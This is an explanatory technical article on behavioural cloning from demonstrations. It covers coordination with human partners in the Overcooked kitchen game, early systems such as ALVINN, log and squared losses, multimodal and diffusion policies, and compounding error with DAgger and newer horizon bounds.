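# Behavioural cloning from expert demonstrations and its failures with human partners

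## Policies, demonstrations and the roles people play

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to do a task by copying a person who can do it. Someone records the situation the person faced and the action they took at each moment, and a learning program then fits a rule that predicts the action from the situation. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind of procedure used to train a photo-labelling program on labelled photos. Cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, also called learning from demonstration. Engineers have used it since about 1990 to steer vans and fly simulated aircraft, and the supervised fine-tuning of large language models on example answers is a version of the same idea.

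### Two cooks in one kitchen

This section explains its terms using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks, each controlled by a person or a program, share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter.

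The state, or situation, is everything about the kitchen that matters at one moment: where the cooks stand, what they carry, how full each pot is. An action is one of six things a cook can do in a time step: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves something depending on what the cook is facing. The reward is the number of points the game gives for what has just happened, here 20 for every soup served, and the cooks share it. The horizon is the number of steps in one attempt at the task, 400 in these experiments. A pair that serves eight soups before time runs out has a total reward, or return, of 160.

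A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including states that nobody has yet been in. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, from stochastic policies, which draw the action from a probability distribution. Suppose a cook holding an onion can reach the pot by going left or right around a counter. A deterministic policy might send the cook left every time. A stochastic one might send the cook left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, written π(left | s) = 0.7 and π(right | s) = 0.3, where s is the state. A little randomness also gets cooks out of a deadlock. If two cooks meet head-on in a narrow aisle and each has a deterministic policy that gives "forward", they will stand there until the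 horizon runs out, because the state never changes and so neither do their actions.

A demonstration is a record of the states a person encountered while doing a task and the actions they took in them: (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on to the end. Carroll and colleagues split the record of each two-person game into two demonstrations, one per cook. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, pointed out that a person at the controls pursues one goal for a while and then switches to another, so the action depends on the goal as well as the state, and the goal exists only in the person's head. When a cook sets down a plate, the log shows the plate on the counter but not whether the cook was clearing space or had dropped a plan to serve.

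Reinforcement learning is the main alternative to copying. A program tries actions, observes the next state and the reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over the whole attempt. Formally, it aims to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t, the sum runs over the steps up to the horizon, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. This method requires a reward and, in a shared kitchen, a partner to cook with, but no demonstrations.

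Self-play fills that second place with a copy of the program itself. The method is still in use. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents are instructed to maximise only the return from self-play in *Overcooked V2*, a newer version of the kitchen game. But two copies can settle on habits that no outsider shares. Carroll and colleagues mention programs trained together on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. The programs came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess at once.

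The best response to a partner with a fixed policy ρ is the policy π that maximises J(π, ρ), the expected return when π and ρ cook together. A different partner may have a different best response. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a popular way to build agents that must work with people, which is to train a best response to a human model, a policy that stands in for the person. The human model is often a behavioural clone.

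### Demonstrator, partner, teacher

So a person can play quite different roles, and readers can easily lose track of which one a given result is about.

A demonstrator does the task and leaves a record. The clone learns from that record and then takes the demonstrator's place. It succeeds if it does the task as the demonstrator would have.

A partner stays in the kitchen and the agent has to fit in with what they do, so copying them may be wrong. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, one soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The person stands close to the dishes and the finished soup, while the agent stands at the unfinished pot. Because of the kitchen's layout, the most efficient plan is for the person to turn round and fetch the onion while the agent serves. But the person is visibly heading for a plate. An agent whose policy assumes an optimal partner also goes for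 a plate, and nobody fetches the onion.

A teacher watches the learner act and responds. The response may be a corrective label, meaning the action the learner should have taken in a situation it reached ("left, towards the pot"), or evaluative feedback, meaning praise, blame or a rating for the action it did take. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, distinguish demonstrating from teaching by who performs the task. In "human-centric" learning the person performs it, while in "robot-centric" learning the robot performs it and the person corrects. The participants in their study turned a steering wheel to correct recordings of a simulated car. The car did not respond to the wheel, so they could not see it swerve when they turned too far, as a driver would.

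One project can put people in more than one of these roles. Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing with people, trained clones on the records, used the clones as practice partners for another agent, and then paired that agent with real people. The clones predicted the real partners' moves rather poorly but were still useful for practice. A clone that would be a bad replacement for a person can therefore be a decent practice partner, so evidence about how well it suits one use does not show whether it suits the other.

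### Where the method came from

Histories of behavioural cloning usually start with *ALVINN* (1988), in which Pomerleau described a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. The name stands for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. The network took in a coarse camera image and a laser range reading, and had 45 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van followed whichever output was most active, so the policy was deterministic. Pomerleau trained this first network on 1,200 computer-generated road images, not on human driving. Each image was paired with a calculated answer, the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. The van drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau planned to train the network on a human driver's steering, but saw that it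 would need examples of getting back to the road centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported that the ALVINN network could learn to drive in under five minutes by watching a person. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* gives a fuller account. A person drove at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained on the current camera image, with the person's steering as the correct output. The network then drove the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road not used in training.

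A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road and so never shows a behavioural clone how to return to it. To train ALVINN, Pomerleau therefore shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and used geometry to adjust the driver's steering for each shifted view. Only one in every 15 new training examples kept the driver's original steering.

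Another group, including Donald Michie, Claude Sammut and Michael Bain, came to cloning from an interest in skills that people have but cannot put into words. According to Bratko, Michie coined the phrase "behavioural cloning". Bratko's experiment shows why the approach appealed to them. Two students who had managed to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart spent about a week trying to write their skill as a program. None of their programs completed the task, although a one-line formula from control theory does. One of the students later fed recordings of careful play to a learning program and got several controllers that worked.

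Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, tried behavioural cloning on a flight simulator. Bain and Sammut (2001) describe the experiment in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*. Three people each flew the same seven-stage plan 30 times, from take-off to landing, which gave about 90,000 recorded events. Pilots take at least a second to react to something sudden, so the researchers paired each action with the state of the aircraft some moments earlier. For each control in each stage, a program then built decision trees, or chains of yes-or-no questions about the instrument readings. One pilot's take-off rule was roughly to wait until the aircraft was moving, pull back on the stick until the elevation reading passed 4, then return the stick to level.

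The pilots flew the same plan in different ways. A pilot can hold a steady height by adjusting the throttle, since more speed gives more lift, or by repeatedly adjusting the elevators, which tip the nose up or down. Sammut and colleagues therefore kept the three sets of data apart and built one autopilot per pilot. They also had to work out the categories of control movements separately for each pilot. Schrum and colleagues cite a 1992 paper of Sammut's for the point that people differ in how they give feedback, but the flights show that people differ in how they demonstrate a task.

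These clones flew but were brittle. Bain and Sammut observe that such a clone only links situations to actions, without representing a goal, and can fail entirely in a situation outside its training data. The rules were also hard to read, with 8,542 lines of code for the landing stage alone.

### What "expert" means

Papers on cloning usually use the word "expert" for the person who supplies the data. The word suggests mastery, which the person sometimes has, but the method does not require it because the training program treats whatever the person did as the right answer.

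Pomerleau's driver sometimes steered the wrong way for a moment, and those mistakes went into the training set. His network, ALVINN, kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced 15 at a time, mostly ones it already got right. Replacing only those scenes would have slowly filled the store with the driver's mistakes, which the network could not fit, so Pomerleau had the system pick 5 of the 15 at random. Bratko's experts were students. Eight tried the pole-balancing task, with up to 150 attempts each, and the two who went on had at least one success between failures.

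A clone can do better than its source. Bain and Sammut report that their autopilots flew very smoothly although the flight logs were full of spurious actions, because the tree-building program pruned away branches that fitted only a few odd cases. They call this the "clean-up effect", and Bratko says that researchers had seen it occasionally in every domain they had tried. But pruning works on slips because they are rare and irregular. If a pilot does the same unhelpful thing on all 30 flights, the clone will do it too.

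### Bias, preference and feedback style

A habit is a bias if it systematically departs from what would best serve the person's own goal, so pressing the wrong key once doesn't count. For example, a cook who wants to serve as many soups as possible shows a bias if they always stand by the pot for the 20 steps of cooking when they could fetch a nearby clean dish in that time.

A preference is what the person wants, which may differ from what the task's score rewards. Schrum and colleagues mention one driver who prefers the scenic route and another who prefers the fastest. The first driver arrives later, but this isn't a mistake, because that driver wanted the scenic route.

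A feedback style is a teacher's characteristic way of correcting or rating. In the driving study, some people turned the wheel too far and others not far enough, and some corrected early and others late. Teachers who want the same route can still differ in style, so a preference for scenic roads is not a feedback style.

A bias and a preference can look identical in a log of somebody's behaviour. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) adds tomatoes to the kitchen. In one of its layouts, the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes many extra moves, so the best plan for the score is to cook only onions. If a person still fetches tomatoes every time, they may dislike onions, which is the explanation Yu and colleagues have in mind and would make the choice a preference. But the choice would be a bias if the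 person wants the highest score, learned the game in a kitchen where the tomatoes were close by, and has never noticed the longer walk.

Yu and colleagues call the dislike of onions a "bias" too, because they measure departures from the game's reward. Cooking tomatoes does not depart from what the person wants. They also prove that any fixed policy is optimal under some hidden reward. Any habit, however clumsy, can therefore be explained as a preference, although the proof does not show that every habit is one.

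A partner in the middle of a game may hardly need to know whether a person is fetching tomatoes because they dislike onions or because they misjudged the walk. Yu and colleagues show an agent that had trained only with onion-cooking partners and kept adding onions to the person's tomatoes, producing mixed soups worth nothing. Joining in with the tomatoes would have been better whatever the person's reason. The reason matters a great deal once a clone takes the person's place. A clone fitted to this log will fetch tomatoes in either case, which is what the cook who dislikes onions wanted but repeats the mistake of the cook who misjudged the walk.

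## How behavioural cloning fits a policy to demonstrations

Gammelli and colleagues divide behavioural cloning into four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a type of model for the policy, choose a loss, and adjust the model to minimise that loss. In practice, engineers also have to decide which facts about the situation to give the model and check the clone before they let it act.

### From a log to a policy

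The first step produces a log of state-action pairs. In the kitchen game, a full attempt gives 400 pairs per cook, so twenty recorded cooks would give 8,000. The simplest training programs treat each pair as a separate example and ignore the order of the pairs.

If the log also records the score, engineers can keep only the demonstrations with the highest returns, or give extra weight to actions that did better than the average action in the same state. Gammelli and colleagues describe both methods. Either method reduces the influence of sloppy demonstrators, but it can also reduce the influence of people whose preferences lower their score. For example, a strict filter would drop a cook who scores badly because they dislike onions and make tomato soup instead.

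The next step is to choose the features, the numbers that describe a state to the model. Engineers leave out some of the details that have no bearing on the task, but omitting a relevant one can make the demonstrations look inconsistent. Suppose cooks go left around a counter whenever their partner stands on the right, and the features omit the partner's position. The training data will then show cooks sometimes going left and sometimes going right in what looks like the same state.

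The model can be a decision tree, a neural network or anything else that turns features into an action. It has to be flexible enough to capture what the person did, but a very flexible model may also memorise their mistakes. Most methods discard the demonstrations after training, but the one in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) keeps them. It finds the recorded states most similar to the current one. For each of these neighbours, it predicts an action from the neighbour's action and the difference between the two states, and then it combines the predictions. The method beat standard cloning by 15 to 46% on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Pfeifer and colleagues warn that simply averaging the neighbours' actions can blur actions that should stay distinct, and the same can happen inside a neural network.

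The loss measures how badly the model's predictions fit the recorded actions. Fitting a neural network means computing the loss on a batch of pairs, changing the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeating this many thousands of times.

To validate the clone, engineers compute its loss on demonstrations they kept out of training. They should hold back whole demonstrations, because neighbouring time steps are nearly identical and a random split of time steps would test the clone on near copies of its training data. Even then, clones with similar losses can differ in how often they succeed at the task. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared several kinds of clone on Tool-Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion. Their validation losses were about the same, but one kind succeeded in 78% of attempts and another in 58%. So engineers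 also run the clone on the task and count how often it succeeds.

Once deployed, the clone takes the current state as input and outputs an action, and repeats this at each step until the horizon. Its own actions now determine which states follow, so small errors can compound.

### Log loss and the split at the counter

When there are only a few possible actions, the model is usually a classifier. For the kitchen it outputs six probabilities that add up to 1, one for each thing a cook can do. The usual loss is the log loss:

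L(π) = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum runs over all recorded pairs. Each term is close to zero when the clone gives the recorded action a probability close to 1, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

Suppose that in one state, where a cook is holding an onion in front of a counter, 70% of the demonstrators went left and 30% went right. If the clone gives "left" the probability p, its average loss in this state is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 1.39 at p = 0.99. Its minimum is 0.61, at p = 0.7. Minimising log loss therefore makes the clone estimate the distribution of demonstrated actions, including the minority's share.

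*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) treats minimising log loss as maximum likelihood estimation, or picking the policy that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. It proves that the clone's distribution over whole attempts approaches the demonstrator's as demonstrations accumulate, even if the demonstrator acts partly at random. The basic result assumes that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy, which may not be true if its features leave out the partner's position.

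The clone still needs a rule for choosing an action from these probabilities. If it always takes the most likely action, every cook it controls goes left, and the choice made by 30% of demonstrators never appears. If it samples from the distribution, it goes left on about 70 of 100 visits and right on the other 30. Taking the most likely action scores higher on prediction accuracy, matching a randomly chosen demonstrator 70% of the time, while sampling matches only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An engineer who tunes a clone for accuracy will therefore tend to remove the minority behaviour, even though the fitted probabilities captured the split exactly.

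A cruder loss counts the pairs on which the clone and the demonstrator disagree. Under this loss, the best policy is "always left", which disagrees on 30% of pairs. Training therefore removes the minority action, and no method of sampling from the policy can recover it.

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is behavioural cloning. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the demonstrations are example answers. Foster and colleagues note that ordinary language-model training is also based on log loss. The fitted model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Always choosing the most likely token gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, barring computing quirks, while sampling tokens according to their probabilities gives varied answers. If 70% of the example answers to a question begin with "Yes"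 and 30% with "No", the first method would never begin an answer with "No".

### Squared loss and the obstacle

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so there is no short list of actions to classify. The traditional choice is a model f that outputs one number per state, fitted with the squared loss:

L(f) = Σ (f(sₜ) − aₜ)²

If several demonstrators faced the same state and took actions aᵢ, the single prediction c with the smallest total squared error, Σ(c − aᵢ)², is the mean of their actions, because the derivative 2Σ(c − aᵢ) is zero when c is the average of the aᵢ. A policy trained with squared loss therefore learns an estimate of the mean action and nothing else about the distribution.

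The mean is a sensible summary if one driver steers 9 degrees left and another 11. But suppose there is an obstacle in the road, and half the drivers steer 30 degrees left while the other half steer 30 degrees right. The mean is 0 degrees, which is straight into the obstacle. No driver did that, but it has a lower loss than either safe path. Steering straight has an average squared error of 30² = 900, while steering 30 degrees right matches half the drivers and is 60 degrees off for the others, which averages 1,800. More data will not help, because it only makes the estimate of the mean more precise.

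Other losses for predicting a single number do little better here. With absolute error, every angle from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right has the same average error of 30 degrees, so training does not favour a safe angle.

Adding randomness does not necessarily help either. A common stochastic policy outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and engineers fit it with log loss. The best-fitting curve in this example is centred on 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 30, so about two thirds of its draws fall between the two angles that the drivers used. Because a bell curve has only one peak, even the best fit cannot match choices that cluster at two angles.

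One old remedy is to divide the range of actions into bins and train the policy to choose among them. The 45 steering outputs of Pomerleau's ALVINN network could in principle represent one peak on the left and another on the right. But finer control needs more bins, and the number of combinations becomes very large for a robot arm with seven joints.

### When a clone is deterministic

Definitions of behavioural cloning differ on whether the cloned policy is deterministic. Toussaint (2024), in the lecture slides *Imitation Learning*, defines it as a deterministic function from states to controls, while Pfeifer and colleagues define it as a function from states to distributions over actions. Both definitions are in common use.

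Squared-loss regression always produces a deterministic policy. A classifier's policy is also deterministic if it always takes the most likely action and breaks ties the same way each time. If it samples its actions instead, the policy is stochastic except in states where one action has probability 1. When demonstrators always choose the same action in a state, training pushes that action's probability towards 1, because log loss keeps falling as the probability rises.

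Whether people behaved consistently does not determine whether the clone is deterministic. Regression produces a deterministic policy even when the drivers it learns from are wildly inconsistent. A deterministic clone takes the same action in the same state, but "same state" means that everything the clone reads is the same. A clone that reads the last ten time steps may act differently on two visits to an identical-looking kitchen because it arrived by different routes.

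A deterministic clone can still behave differently from one attempt to the next. Pan and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen where a robot arm has several jobs to do and the demonstrators did them in different orders. Over 1,000 attempts, deterministic policies finished the jobs in about as wide a range of orders as policies designed to be random. Pan and colleagues explain that the clones switched abruptly from one order to another after small changes in what they observed. Each clone had one fixed action for each state, but its behaviour varied because no two attempts passed through quite the same states.

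### Policies that can hold several options

A mode is a cluster of demonstrated actions, and demonstrations are multimodal when they contain several modes in the same state. The drivers at the obstacle produce two modes. In the past few years, engineers have built several kinds of policy that can represent both.

The most direct approach is a mixture, in which the model outputs several weighted bell curves instead of one, for example with half the probability around 30 degrees left and half around 30 degrees right. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a related method, Behavior Transformers, which sort the demonstrated actions into clusters, predict a cluster from the recent observations, and then predict a fine adjustment within it.

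Another approach is to train a model that scores any proposed action in a given state, and to search for a high-scoring action at run time. The model can score several different actions highly without giving the highest score to an action between them. On one insertion task with a one-millimetre tolerance, this type of clone succeeded in 83.3% of attempts and squared-loss regression in 6.7%, according to *Physical AI*.

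A latent-variable policy adds a hidden code for whatever the state doesn't determine, such as which side to pass on. During training, an encoder computes the code from the demonstrated action. At run time there is no demonstrated action, so the program draws a code at random. Training therefore includes a penalty, with an adjustable weight, that keeps the codes close to the distribution the program will later draw from. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that this penalty can remove the useful information from the code. The code must carry at least one bit about the action to distinguish two equally common modes without error, and a heavier penalty reduces how much it can carry. They calculate that the default weight in ACT, a popular method of this kind, will probably produce a policy with a single mode.

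Diffusion policies have had the most attention since *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods on 15 robot tasks. Their method comes from image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to a demonstrated action, and the network learns to remove it, given the state. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until an action remains.

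The closely related flow policies are easier to write down. Training picks a demonstrated action a, a random noise value z and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes them into t·a + (1 − t)·z. The network receives the mixture, the time and the state, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. At run time the policy draws a fresh z and follows the predicted directions in small steps. Some starting values lead to 30 degrees left and others to 30 degrees right. Fixing the starting noise at zero makes the policy deterministic.

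Such policies can fail because the starting noise forms one connected cloud, while the modes are separate. The cloud therefore has a border between noise that leads left and noise that leads right. Unless the network changes its output very sharply there, starting values near the border end up between the modes, at the obstacle. Datres and colleagues saw this in simulated navigation. On one task with 16 valid routes, the flow policy found all or nearly all of the routes but reached the goal in only 47% of attempts, and an estimated 46% of in-between noise led to invalid paths.

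Many current clones also predict several actions at once, which is called action chunking. The policy takes in the current state, outputs perhaps the next eight steering angles, and carries them out before observing the state again. This makes movements smoother and keeps the clone from choosing a new route at every step. *Physical AI* points out that chunking alone does not prevent averaging. The average of a full swerve to the left and a full swerve to the right is still a straight line. Chunking does make the modes easier to see, because a longer chunk can contain a choice that a single action doesn't. Two drivers may turn the wheel almost identically for a fraction of a second and be on opposite sides of the road two seconds later.

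### Whether the advantage comes from the modes

Recent work makes it hard to maintain that diffusion policies succeed on the usual benchmarks because they can represent all the different ways people demonstrate a task, which regression cannot do. That was the standard explanation for a few years.

Pan and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair because the diffusion and flow policies used newer and better networks. They gave regression the same networks and compared it with flow policies on 28 benchmarks. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful, mostly tasks that demand high precision. Regression did about as well on Push-T, a task often used as an example of multimodality, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place and can go round it on either side.

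They then looked for the modes directly. At states chosen to be ambiguous, actions drawn from the flow policy formed a single cluster. They also replaced the flow policy's random draw with the average of 64 draws, which should fail badly if some draws go left and others go right. Success fell from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang. Finally, they retrained both kinds of clone on data from a deterministic demonstrator, which leaves no second mode to fit. The flow policy's lead on Tool-Hang shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, so hidden variety in the human data may account for part of the lead.

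To find the rest, Pan and colleagues built a simpler policy that makes two passes. In training, the first pass predicts the demonstrated action from the state alone, and the second predicts it again from the state plus a slightly noisy copy of that action. At run time, the second pass refines the output of the first. This policy is deterministic and is not trained to fit a distribution, but it performed about as well as the flow policies. Training noise without the second pass did no better than regression, and a second pass without the noise did worse. They conclude that the benefit comes from combining repeated correction with noise in training. In states slightly off the demonstrated path, these policies produced actions more like the ones experts took nearby, though nobody has yet explained why.

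Two further results fit this account. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed a control problem with a smooth, deterministic expert, so there was only one mode. A diffusion policy still strayed less than one trained with squared-loss regression, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the error further. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes per state in the standard datasets. Their estimate was between 1.0 and 1.1 for Push-T and no higher than 1.23 for any simulated benchmark, so the ability to handle several modes is of little use on such data.

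That finding applies to benchmarks and does not make the obstacle example unrealistic. Datres and colleagues also recorded demonstrations for a surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. A policy trained by regression averaged the two grasps and failed every time, while another policy, which had collapsed to one grasp during training, succeeded in 85% of attempts. One good mode is enough for a robot that only has to complete the task, but a clone that has to represent how a group of people behave needs both.

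Diffusion policies can in theory represent several ways of doing a task, but they have a poor record of reproducing them in practice. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that a standard diffusion policy mostly used one way of doing each task, even though the demonstrations were evenly balanced between the different ways. It used the same way in 97.6% of attempts on Push-T and 96.7% on a block-stacking task. On a shoe-placing task with four demonstrated ways, one never appeared. This is a worse form of the 70/30 problem, because the rarely used way was demonstrated as often as the dominant one, and the policy was not set to take the most likely action.

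Part of the reason may be how people record demonstrations. A robot's camera images never repeat exactly, so each recorded state comes with only one action, the one the person happened to take. The data then can't distinguish a person who could have gone either way from one who always goes left in exactly that state. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that diffusion policies fit the second case when data are scarce. The experiment used an artificial task with four valid clusters of actions in every state, and 1,000 recorded actions in total. With one action for each of 1,000 states, the trained policy memorised that action and left out the other three clusters. With 100 actions for each of 10 states, it spread its choices evenly over all four. The difference disappeared with 100,000 recorded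 actions, when even the policy trained on one action per state had enough examples from neighbouring states to learn all four options.

Their remedy is to return to some of the states and ask the demonstrator again. They tested it on a simulated robot that unloads boxes from a truck, collecting ten answers at a random tenth of the time steps and keeping the total amount of training data the same. In one state with four possible grasps, ten draws from the resulting policy included three of them, while ten draws from the ordinary clone were all the same grasp. The new policy also did much better when a search program could pick the best of several proposed actions.

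The demonstrator in the truck experiment was a planning program, and collecting the data took about 30 times as much computing as usual. In principle, a person could give the demonstrations in a simulator, since it can be reset to the same spot. But the method treats the ten answers from that spot as independent draws from one distribution. A planner with a random seed can supply those, whereas a person may go right for a change or left again out of habit, so each answer may depend on the earlier ones.

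## Why a clone's errors can grow once it acts on its own

A clone's mistakes carry over into later steps, because each action helps to decide which state it meets next. If a cloned cook puts an onion down where no demonstrator ever left one, the training data contain no example of what to do about it. A program that labels photos does not have this problem, since mistaking a cat for a dog does not affect the next photo.

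Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the clone meets when it acts. Each action changes the next situation, so small prediction errors can grow into large failures, which is called compounding error. Pfeifer and colleagues point out that training fits the clone's predictions to the recorded actions in the recorded states but does not constrain them in other states. The clone may therefore act erratically in the states its mistakes lead to.

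In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a clone to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-perfect planning program. The planner always jumped well ahead of an obstacle, so its records never showed Mario standing right up against one. The clone sometimes failed to jump in time, walked Mario into the obstacle and got stuck. More records of the planner's games did not help, since the planner never got stuck.

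### A bound that grows with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the damage. Take a task with a horizon of T steps, in which the clone can lose at most one point per step, and a deterministic demonstrator. Let ε be the clone's average error rate on the demonstrator's states, meaning how often it would choose a different action from the demonstrator's there. The clone then loses at most T²ε points more than the demonstrator. The reasoning takes three steps:

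1. Until its first mistake, the clone has done what the demonstrator would have done, so it is in a state that the demonstrator would have reached too. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the clone's error rate on the demonstrator's states at that step.
2. After the first mistake, the error rate from training guarantees nothing, because it covers only the demonstrator's states. In the worst case the clone loses every remaining point, which is at most T.
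3. The expected loss is therefore at most T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T). The sum in brackets is T times the average error rate, or Tε, which gives T²ε.

Suppose the clone errs with probability ε = 0.001 at each step and can never recover. It keeps the point for step t only if it has made no mistake through that step, which has probability 0.999ᵗ. Adding these probabilities over all T steps gives the expected number of points it keeps, and it loses the rest. If it could recover immediately, it would lose only the points for the steps on which it erred, which is Tε on average.

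| Horizon | Chance of at least one mistake | Steps lost, no recovery | Steps lost, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 400 (the kitchen game) | 33% | 71 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1 |

A clone that cannot recover from its errors loses about 75 times as many steps on a task ten times as long. The factor would be 100 if the loss grew exactly with the square of the horizon, but a clone cannot lose more steps than the task contains, so the growth slows down.

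These losses are smaller than T²ε, which is 10 steps for a horizon of 100, because mistakes spread evenly over the task come halfway through on average. The loss can reach the full T²ε if all the risk of a first mistake falls on the first step. For example, a clone might turn into a side corridor at the start with probability Tε and then do everything wrong there. Its average error rate on the demonstrator's states is still ε, because the demonstrator never enters the corridor and mistakes there don't count towards it, but the clone loses nearly T points with probability Tε. According to Foster and colleagues, Ross and Bagnell built such a case with only three states.

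### Recovery and DAgger

A clone can recover from an error only if the task allows it to get back on course and the clone has learned how. The Mario game allowed recovery, since the planner could have got Mario over the obstacle within moments, but the clone had no example to copy.

Ross and colleagues measure the first requirement with a number u, the most extra points that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. They prove that a learner loses at most uTε points more than the expert, but here ε is the error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches. If u is one or two points, the bound grows in proportion to the horizon T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the attempt, u may be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

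Ordinary cloning does not control this second error rate, because its training data come from the demonstrator's states. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues designed to control it:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a first policy learns from the records.
2. The learner acts, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would take there.
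3. The new labels join all the earlier data, and the next policy learns from the whole pool.
4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, the engineers keep the policy that did best in validation.

The expert can also take the controls part of the time in early rounds, because a poor first policy may otherwise fill the data with states that later policies never visit. In the Mario test, Mario's average distance per stage, out of about 4,250, was 3,030 when the planner shared control this way and 2,980 when it did not. Ross and colleagues suspect that, without shared control, the early rounds contained too many near-identical frames of Mario stuck in one place.

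Another test of DAgger, with a human driver as the expert, used Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. Ordinary clones fell off just as often after training on more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding about 1,000 labelled images, the learner never fell off. The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, which limits the effect of a single mistake.

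The gain was much smaller in a handwriting test, where the program read a word letter by letter and used its guess at the previous letter to help identify the next. The program got 83.6% of letters right with ordinary supervised training and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input because the image of the next letter stayed the same, so errors compounded little.

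*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard remedy for compounding errors. However, DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action for situations the clone got into, and people do this less reliably than a planning program.

### When cloning needs no more than linear growth

For years the accepted view was that cloning suffers quadratic growth and that only interactive methods such as DAgger can avoid it. Foster and colleagues showed that this is wrong for a large class of problems. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the clone minimises log loss and the model can represent the demonstrator's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

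J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The left side is the demonstrator's expected return minus the clone's. R is the largest possible total score, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of different policies the model can represent. A version for models with infinitely many policies uses a different complexity measure. The horizon, T, does not appear as a separate term. If every step is worth a point, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with the horizon, but if the score only records success or failure, R is 1 and a longer task does not raise the bound.

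The proof considers whole attempts instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the clone and the demonstrator disagree at least once during an attempt. This probability is the same whichever of them is acting, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. Covariate shift therefore does not increase ρ. An attempt without a disagreement loses no reward and any other attempt loses at most R, so the expected loss of reward is at most Rρ. Foster and colleagues show that training with log loss makes ρ shrink in proportion to 1/n, whatever the horizon.

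Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds for any given error rate per step, but that rate can fall as demonstrations get longer, because longer demonstrations contain more evidence. The table above kept the error rate at 0.001, so the chance of at least one mistake rose from 9.5% at 100 steps to 63% at 1,000. If this chance instead stays at about 9.5%, as the new bound allows, the error rate per step is only about 0.0001 at 1,000 steps, and the clone loses about 48 steps instead of 368. The loss is then ten times what it was at 100 steps, for a task ten times as long.

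The bound grows linearly with the horizon only if the clone shares parameters across steps, using one network for all of them. Nearly all practical systems do this. If engineers instead fit a separate policy for every step, log |Π|, the log of the number of candidate policies, also grows with the horizon, and the bound becomes quadratic when every step is worth a point. DAgger can do better than cloning in that case. Foster and colleagues prove that, with shared parameters, no method can improve on linear growth in general, even if it can query the expert and mistakes are easy to recover from.

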